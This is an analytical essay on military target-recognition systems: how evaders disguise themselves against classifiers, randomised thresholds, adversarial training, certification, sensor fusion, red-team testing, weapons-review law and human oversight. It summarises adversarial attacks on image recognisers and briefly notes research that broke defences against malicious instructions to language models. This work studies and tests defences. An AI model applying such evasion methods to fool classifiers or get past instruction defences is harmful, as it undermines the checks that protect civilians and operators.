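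That day a federal judge in New York ruled that the Defense Department had adopted the memo as its "working law". An agency may not apply secret law, so the government could no longer withhold the memo as legal advice or internal deliberation. It could still claim that the memo was confidential advice to the president if few people outside his circle had seen it, so the judge demanded a list of everyone who had. The government asked him to withdraw that demand. On 27 October he refused and called the government's arguments "baseless" (Engelmayer, 2026, *Opinion & Order*), but he had not yet decided whether the public could read the memo.

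### Legal standards and detection signs

A legal standard defines whom a force may attack and how sure it must be. A detection sign is something the force treats as evidence, such as a phone whose SIM card changes every week. The American documents contain a good deal about standards but almost nothing about signs.

| Document | What the public can read | What the government withheld |
|---|---|---|
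| 2013 guidance | Near certainty that a lawful target is present and that no non-combatant will be hurt | The facts that a target's profile must contain |
| 2017 rules, in force again since 2025 | Lawful targets only; near certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt | How sure the operator must be that the target is there |
| 2025 memo on boat strikes | Nothing officially | The whole memo |

A fighter gains little from reading the standards in the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). He could stop being a member of a group that threatens Americans only if he left the group or it stopped threatening them, and either would suit the operator. The document's few concrete examples, vehicles rigged as bombs and stores of explosives, are also safe to publish because a group could avoid them only by giving up its bombs. A published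 list of suspicious phone habits, by contrast, would be out of date within days because fighters would change their habits.

Publishing a promise not to strike when civilians might die can help fighters work out where to hide. But they hardly needed an official document to discover this. Al-Qaeda's men were moving from the tribal areas to crowded cities years before anyone outside the US government had read the 2013 guidance.

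If a government publishes its targeting standard but not the signs it uses to apply it, the public has limited means of checking that standard. The Intercept complained in *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) that the newly released guidance gave no new insight into what kind of intelligence was needed to decide that someone could be killed. Officials may also depart from the written rules. The 2017 rules required near certainty that non-combatants would be safe. However, according to the ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*, Biden's officials found that in some countries their predecessors had accepted only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

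The government could have its criteria reviewed without revealing them to opponents. It has already given Engelmayer the boat memo to read in private, and a court or inspector could examine detection signs in the same way. A reviewer with access to past cases could judge whether a sign separates fighters from civilians.

### Changing the criteria

An opponent who watches for long enough can work out an operator's signs even if the operator keeps them secret. Changing the signs helps only if the operator does so faster than the opponent learns them. In an earlier example, a fighter wanted to know whether a certain kind of truck drew attacks, and he needed 43 safe trips to put the chance below 10 per cent. If the operator changes its rule every 30 trips, he still puts the chance at 18 per cent when his evidence goes out of date. But a group that pools its members' experience completes 30 trips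 much sooner than one man, and an army that has captured a working image recogniser may need only an afternoon to learn the rule.

Few criteria change nearly this fast. The American policy rules changed in 2017, 2022 and 2025, each time because a new president disagreed with the last one. Image recognisers can change faster, but both sides have to keep adapting, since a new paint pattern on a truck works only until the enemy retrains its software.

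Rotating through a small set of rules is less useful than it sounds. A fighter who gave up his phone because of one rule may not start using one again when the operator switches to another, so the first rule identifies fewer people when the operator returns to it. Over time he may learn all the rules and live in a way that avoids matching any of them.

Shao and colleagues' method for hidden rules is to change them less often. The decision-maker keeps each rule until it has produced a certain number of mistakes, 12 if γ is 0.9, which gives people time to update their idea of the rule and makes their behaviour easier to interpret. This leaves a drone operator with an awkward choice, because it wants fighters' idea of the rule to be out of date but needs to understand what it is seeing.

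Every new rule also needs testing before anyone relies on it, because otherwise the operator is testing it on the first people it attacks. Suppose checkers investigate a random sample of the people a new rule flags. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of the people flagged were civilians, they would need a sample of 29 people, all confirmed as fighters. If they found one civilian, they would need a sample of 46. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a hundred were civilians, they would need 299 people, all confirmed as fighters. An operator that changes its rule every month would need a new sample every month, and the NSA had only seven known couriers in all.

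### Random thresholds

An evader who has learned a fixed threshold can stay just below it in complete safety. Adding a random element means the evader can no longer be certain of being safe. Random airport searches have the same advantage over a passenger profile that attackers have fully probed.

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný studied randomised detection thresholds in computer security in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. In their example, an attacker guessing passwords on a server decides how many to try per second, and the defender decides how many attempts trigger an investigation. With a fixed threshold, the attacker works at the highest speed below it, but if the defender sometimes uses a much lower threshold, the attacker has to slow down or accept a real chance of detection.

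Lisý and colleagues tested random switching between thresholds on 34 performance curves from a real detection system. It reduced the defender's losses by 5 to 20 per cent compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15 per cent on average. These figures assume that the attacker knows how often the defender uses each threshold. If both sides choose at the same time, the average reduction is only 9 per cent, because the attacker has to vary his behaviour too. The defender can therefore safely disclose how often it uses each threshold, and may even benefit from doing so, as long as nobody can predict which one it will use next.

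The fighter in the worked example faces the same problem if the operator randomly uses a threshold of 3 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise. If he drops B and C, he loses 3 and still has a one-in-four chance of losing the 4 that escape is worth to him, an average loss of 1. The total is 4, the same as he loses by doing nothing, so he doesn't disguise himself. The rule flags him every time but flags the civilian with B and C only a quarter of the time.

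### Choosing between classifiers at random

An operator can also switch at random between whole classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li studied two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ (delta) of all inputs. The evader designs a disguise that is certain to fool one of them. If the operator uses the other, the disguise works with probability 1−Δ.

Let p be the probability that the operator uses the first classifier. An evader who prepares for that classifier gets through with probability p + (1−p)(1−Δ), which is 1 − Δ + pΔ. If he prepares for the second, he gets through with probability 1 − pΔ. He picks the option with the higher probability, so the operator does best by making the two equal, which means setting p to one half. The operator should toss a fair coin even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other on ordinary cases, because that accuracy makes no difference against someone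 who has prepared a disguise for the classifier in use.

The benefit is small, however. At p = ½ the evader succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two classifiers that each make mistakes on 5 per cent of inputs can disagree on at most 10 per cent, so the evader still gets through at least 95 per cent of the time. Better classifiers agree more often, so randomising between them helps less. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on emails, randomising made a pair of classifiers harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the classifiers had more data to learn from. Taken literally, the formula implies that a defender should pair the two most dissimilar classifiers available, however bad they are, which Vorobeychik and Li called "clearly unreasonable in practice".

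Repeated checks help, but they won't catch a disguise that fools both classifiers, however often the operator chooses between them at random. An evader who knows both classifiers well enough can look for such a disguise from the start.

Vorobeychik and Li found that when attacks are indiscriminate, as most spam is, the operator should usually use the better classifier rather than randomise. This finding fits a militia that simply buys cheaper phones better than it fits a fighter who studies one enemy to stay alive, whose behaviour is closer to a targeted attack.

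### Why an attack cannot be random

In one example from Lisý and colleagues, the defender's best mix of thresholds includes one so low that it flags nearly 80 per cent of harmless events, and the defender uses it 13.5 per cent of the time. This is tolerable because a false alarm only means someone spends a few minutes looking at failed logins.

Suppose the random threshold in the worked example decided whom to attack instead of whom to check. On a quarter of the draws, the operator would attack the civilian with B and C. The evidence about him is the same whichever threshold the computer draws. If that evidence is too weak to justify an attack, a low draw doesn't make it stronger, and the law requires the operator to treat him as a civilian when there is doubt. If the evidence is strong enough, the draw's only effect is to spare him some of the time.

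The American standard of near certainty that a lawful target is present also weighs against randomising, because that certainty can't depend on a random number. Both the 2013 guidance and the 2017 rules allow exceptions to their policy standards, but they still require every operation to comply with the law. The objection also applies to Lavender's threshold, which the army lowered on days when targets ran short, according to the officers who used it. The change wasn't random, but it didn't reflect new evidence about any given person.

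An operator may therefore randomise only above the legal standard of proof. It could hold fire at random against some verified fighters, or vary the order in which it attacks them, as long as it still takes the required precautions for civilians. But evaders keep their safe region below that standard, where the operator may not attack at all, so randomising loses its main advantage when the decision is whether to kill.

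Surveillance is different because the operator doesn't have to know that someone is a fighter before watching him. It can send a drone over a randomly chosen road or recheck a few people its rule passed over, so no disguise guarantees that a fighter will avoid attention. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) makes a similar separation in computer security. The system first learns what attackers prefer, then decides what to do, possibly at random, within the limits of staff and budget.

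Random watching takes a lot of surveillance time and falls mostly on civilians. In the hypothetical district with 100 fighters among 10,000 people, 100 random checks would find one fighter on average. Random watching can also make innocent people look suspicious. If a farmer does something that looks suspicious on one day in a hundred, a crew has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it if it watches him for a day and a 26 per cent chance if it watches him for a month. The operator has to account for how long it has watched someone before it treats what it saw as evidence.

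## Hardening the classifier, testing it and keeping a person in the decision

An operator can also try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Most research on this concerns image recognisers. Engineers have trained them on disguises, proved that certain small changes can't affect them, added other sensors, and programmed them to withhold a classification when an image looks unusual. Each measure reduces accuracy, uses more computing power or takes up somebody's time, and many defences that looked successful failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

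### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, θ (theta), to make its average error on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each picture. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the standard formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

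Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The change δ can alter each pixel's brightness by at most ε. The evader maximizes the loss inside the brackets and the designer minimizes the result, so this is another game in which the designer moves first.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution in small steps. At each step, it changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. It then adjusts θ so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly. With seven steps per picture, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

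Madry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes that include trucks and aeroplanes, and changed each pixel's value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. An ordinary network classified 95 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly but only about 4 per cent of the altered ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 87 and 46 per cent.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura used much more computation and many synthetic pictures to raise accuracy to about 94 per cent on unaltered pictures and 74 per cent on altered ones. They projected that accuracy on altered pictures would level off near 90 per cent however large the networks became. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near that point, because some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original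 object.

A classifier that is right 74 per cent of the time still gets about one picture in four wrong, and that figure applies only to faint changes. White paint on a dark green truck changes pixel values by a hundred steps or more. Engineers can train on bold stripes or patches instead, but they then have to guess which ones the enemy will use, much as the operator in the earlier example had to think of sign D in advance.

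The accuracy lost on unaltered pictures also matters, because most of what a drone sees on a shared road is ordinary traffic. If hardening a recogniser makes it wrongly flag two more civilian vehicles in every hundred, those extra errors occur whether or not a disguised truck is on the road.

### What a certificate covers

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a classifier will resist attack, and a cleverer attack than the one used in training may still fool it. Certified robustness provides a proof, for one image at a time, that no change within a specified set will alter the classifier's answer.

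Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the most widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and lets the classifier vote. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so it can swing only a limited share of the votes. If the leading answer's share is at least p, no change smaller than

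R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make it lose. Here σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

With σ at 0.5 and 90 per cent of the votes, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Suppose a truck covers 700 pixels, as a typical vehicle did from 60 metres up in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, and stripes change half of those pixels by 0.5. The size of that change is 0.5 × √350, or about 9.4. This is nearly 15 times the certified limit, so the proof doesn't apply to the striped truck.

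In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified that their classifier would correctly label 71 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, despite changes of size up to 0.5. Adding more noise would allow certification against larger changes but blur the details that separate one kind of truck from another.

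A different method, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), defends against patches, however conspicuous. It blanks out one part of the picture after another, with enough overlap that at least one blank hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the right answer under every possible pair of blanks, no patch up to the chosen size can change the final result. On ImageNet, this guarantee held for 62 per cent of pictures against patches covering up to 2 per cent of the picture, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84 per cent. The method works better against a decal than a full coat of paint, because a blank large enough to hide all the paint on a truck would also hide the truck.

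None of these proofs shows that the classifier is right about inputs outside the labelled test set. If it mistakes a school bus for a military bus, the proof only guarantees that it will keep making that mistake when the input changes slightly.

### Retraining on the enemy's latest disguise

Retraining the classifier on pictures of vehicles in new paint schemes, as Ukraine would have to do for the striped trucks, deals with a disguise the enemy actually uses, but always after the enemy has started using it.

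Suppose one side takes *b* weeks to collect pictures, retrain, test and update its drones, and the other then takes *a* weeks to notice and repaint. The paint works for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If *b* is three weeks and *a* is five, the paint works 38 per cent of the time. Halving *b* reduces this share to 23 per cent.

Retraining can cause new errors. A network trained mainly on the newest pattern may get worse at recognising older ones, so engineers have to keep the old pictures in the training data. The enemy also has some influence over what the new pictures show, and therefore over the training data. Every update therefore needs new tests, including on civilian vehicles, which lengthens b.

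### Checking one sensor against another

A pattern designed for an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one. Combining the two cameras helps only if the operator decides what should happen when their results conflict. The figures in this table are invented and assume that the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Disguised trucks missed | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60% | 2% |
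| Thermal alone | 20% | 5% |
| Flag if either one does | 12% | 6.9% |
| Flag only if both do | 68% | 0.1% |

Flagging a vehicle when either sensor identifies it as a target defeats most of the disguises, but produces more than three times as many false positives as the camera alone. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false positives, but an evader then has to deceive only one of them. The assumption that the sensors err independently is also optimistic, because a civilian truck of the same make as an army truck may well confuse both at once.

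Most modern systems feed both signals into a single network, which learns how much weight to give each. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng and colleagues attacked driverless-car networks that combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Altering the camera picture alone cut average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lidar data was still correct, but the networks had learned to rely on the camera too.

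DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is preparing test attacks on a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and on a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. Its red team, which plays the enemy, will have to consider effects on several sensors, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

### Declining to decide

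A recogniser can also abstain, giving no answer when a picture is too unlike its training data. To do this, it needs a second score, which measures how unfamiliar the picture is, and a second threshold, above which it abstains.

This could solve the earlier bus problem, where no single threshold could both catch the striped military bus and spare the school bus. If the training pictures included many school buses but nothing with stripes, the recogniser could clear the school bus and refer the striped one to a person.

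If no person is available, however, abstaining means holding fire, which is what the owner of the striped bus wanted. This protects civilians but doesn't stop the evader. If a person is available, each referral takes up some of their time. On a road with 5,000 vehicles a day, a system that finds 2 per cent of ordinary traffic unfamiliar refers 100 harmless vehicles daily, and an enemy can increase the number of referrals by sending out odd-looking objects.

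Unfamiliarity scores can also fail to flag a deliberate disguise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting altered images and defeated all ten with attacks designed to evade the detector. Abstention is probably more useful against accidental novelty, such as mud or an unusual load, than against an opponent who knows how the system measures novelty.

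### Do larger models resist better?

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, are trained on far more varied images than any army's recogniser. A model trained on pictures of zebras, circus lorries and rally cars may well recognise a striped truck, but such models did badly on Fang and colleagues' recoloured cars.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to remove the weakness. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used smaller public models to design faint changes to pictures, then showed the altered pictures to GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three of OpenAI's leading models at the time. More than 90 per cent of the attempts made the models describe something else. These were digital pictures, and newer models have replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence of what paint on a truck could do in 2026. But it shows that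 an evader may not need access to a large model to deceive it.

A model that can read can also be misled by written words, a weakness that simpler recognisers lack. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple. A person who reads the label still sees an apple, but OpenAI's CLIP model classified it as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence.

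### Why a test needs an opponent

Testing a defence against five known attacks shows only how well it resists those five. The recogniser's accuracy against every possible attack can only be the same or lower, so a fixed test gives an upper limit. The true accuracy can be far lower if the defence happens to block the tested attacks without making the recogniser any harder to fool with other attacks.

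A defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. An attack program changes a pixel slightly and measures how the classifier's score changes. Rounding usually erases such a small change, so the score stays the same and the program gets no information about which changes would help. But disguises that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating how to change the pixels, apply it again when checking the result, and succeed as before.

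*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported faults of this kind in defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Of the nine defences it examined, seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculations. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Researchers then began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry checked thirteen defences tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got round all of them. Most of the designers had tried to adapt their attacks, but not hard enough. People who have spent a long time building a defence may be the wrong ones to try to break it.

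The same mistake in testing has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated twelve recent defences against malicious instructions, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.

Such attackers usually have full access to the defence, which an enemy army may lack, so their results are pessimistic. The defence should therefore be tested at several levels of access. A weapon that fails only when the red team has its software is safer than one that fails when the team has only paint and a week to experiment, though an enemy that captures the weapon may gain access to its software too.

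### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Since 2012, American policy has required tests against opponents who adapt. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers both weapons that select their own targets and those that only attack targets a person has selected. The 2023 version requires testing, training and doctrine to ensure that these weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not the countermeasures.

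The directive sets no pass mark and leaves the department to decide which countermeasures are realistic. A test team could satisfy the wording by testing the weapon against a list of last year's disguises, but having resourceful soldiers try to defeat it would be much closer to the clause's purpose. After the first operational tests, any further change to a system, including retraining, requires new verification and testing.

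The 2023 version of the directive took effect on 25 January. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch (2023) recognised that the department was serious about having a process but judged it an inadequate response to the dangers.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, and the 2023 version remains in force unless the department has issued a new text since July. Congress was also working on the subject, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

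### GARD, SABER and the testing office

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on deceiving AI, the earlier of which was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When announcing it, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks, the weakness that adaptive tests kept exposing.

GARD's main published results are tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a public test bed where researchers can run their defences against known attacks and then alter the scenarios. Armory uses a software library that also covers attacks that poison training data or copy models. In March 2024 a DARPA official said the agency had passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). A shared test bed makes it easier to repeat other people's experiments, but someone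 still has to invent new attacks to test against.

The second programme, SABER, is building a red team to attack ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled laboratory conditions, and it is not known how much of their work applies in battle. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

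DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set out a 24-month plan with repeated exercises rather than a single inspection. The red team will get different amounts of information about its targets, so the exercises should show how much that information helps. Results are probably not due soon, since one contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year, $4 million contract for software and field tests only in May 2026.

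The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to test weapons independently. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons under realistic conditions and report on them independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. That December the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made 13 recommendations for improving the department's weapons testing (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025).

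NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 GAO report on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, which is when evaders start to adapt. The division that teaches the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. In January, Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

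### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but it has carried out its own legal reviews since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the legal review.

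A lawyer reviewing a rifle can examine a finished design, but a recogniser's ability to tell soldiers from civilians depends on its training data, its threshold and what the enemy is doing. An error rate measured in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn, even if the software is unchanged. Retraining the recogniser also changes the weapon. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after approval.

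*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. A full review of every monthly update would ground the drones or, more likely, become a formality. Lawyers could instead approve the conditions for an update in advance. A retrained recogniser could go into service if it flagged no more civilian vehicles than its predecessor in a standard test. It would need a new review if it failed the test or if the operator wanted to add a class of target. The test would have to include civilian vehicles from the place where the drones will fly, and it would need updating too.

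### What a person adds

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test with US Marines. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having the Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

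Any sentry would have noticed the somersaulting Marines and the boxes that moved, without having been trained on pictures of either. The test was small and covered one system, and a better recogniser would presumably have done better. But the Marines, who had no access to the software and no training in computer science, beat it within a day by doing things that nobody had thought to film. A person could have caught the mistake only by watching the video, because the robot raised no alert for anyone to review.

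American policy does not specify where in the process the person must be. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, reported that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". British policy describes human control as coming through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian army site. Any of these phrases could cover both an officer who approves a list of names and a pilot who watches a truck for an hour.

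The time a reviewer has for each target makes a large difference. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours. Checking each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which fifty officers working twelve-hour days could finish in about a month. A large army could provide that many officers, so the 20-second check was at least partly a choice about how fast to attack.

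More time doesn't help a reviewer who defers to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues measured this deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers looked at a rapid series of pictures, decided whether one of them showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's assessment. The robot disagreed at random, but the volunteers changed their minds in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They weren't soldiers and no lives depended on their answers, but soldiers have made the same mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the system worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software.

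People can also misidentify targets without software. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota driven by an aid worker through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook containers of water for explosives, and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The air force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other things. The crew expected an attacker in a white Toyota, and each of the aid worker's routine stops seemed to fit that expectation.

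Decoys exploit the same tendency. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles onto wooden replicas of American rocket launchers, which Russian forces had spotted by drone and identified as valuable targets. A person who would easily notice someone walking around disguised as a fir tree may still be completely fooled by a good replica of the target he hopes to find.

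People and software therefore work best together when they make different mistakes and the operator keeps the two judgements separate for as long as possible. A reviewer who records his own view of the video before seeing the machine's score can't just copy the score. This takes longer, and a commander who wants more targets will be tempted to drop the step. Inserting known civilian vehicles among the day's alerts would show whether reviewers are still rejecting wrong targets.

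### Limits on area and time

All these defences are meant to lower the chance of error on each object. An operator can also limit how many objects the weapon classifies. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete an attack within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and a drone wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them. An enemy then finds a way to confuse the recogniser, and the rate rises to 5 per cent.

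| Time the drone may search | Civilian vehicles that pass | Chance of a false positive at 0.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 3% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 80 | 33% | 98% |
| 24 hours | 960 | 99% | Almost 100% |

A ten-minute limit keeps a small error rate from building into a near-certain mistake, though it can't make a confused recogniser safe. The number of warheads sets a firmer limit. A drone with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, however badly its software fails, whereas a sentry gun with a full magazine can fire into a crowd. Unlike a certificate, these limits hold for every kind of disguise, including ones nobody has thought of.

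The operator has to choose the area well. If someone has watched a stretch of road that morning and seen only army traffic, a short search there is much safer than the same search near a market, but the observation soon goes out of date. Evaders can stay out of the area or wait until the search ends. The operator will miss some of them, and commanders will want to widen the area or extend the search, which exposes more civilian vehicles to the same recogniser.
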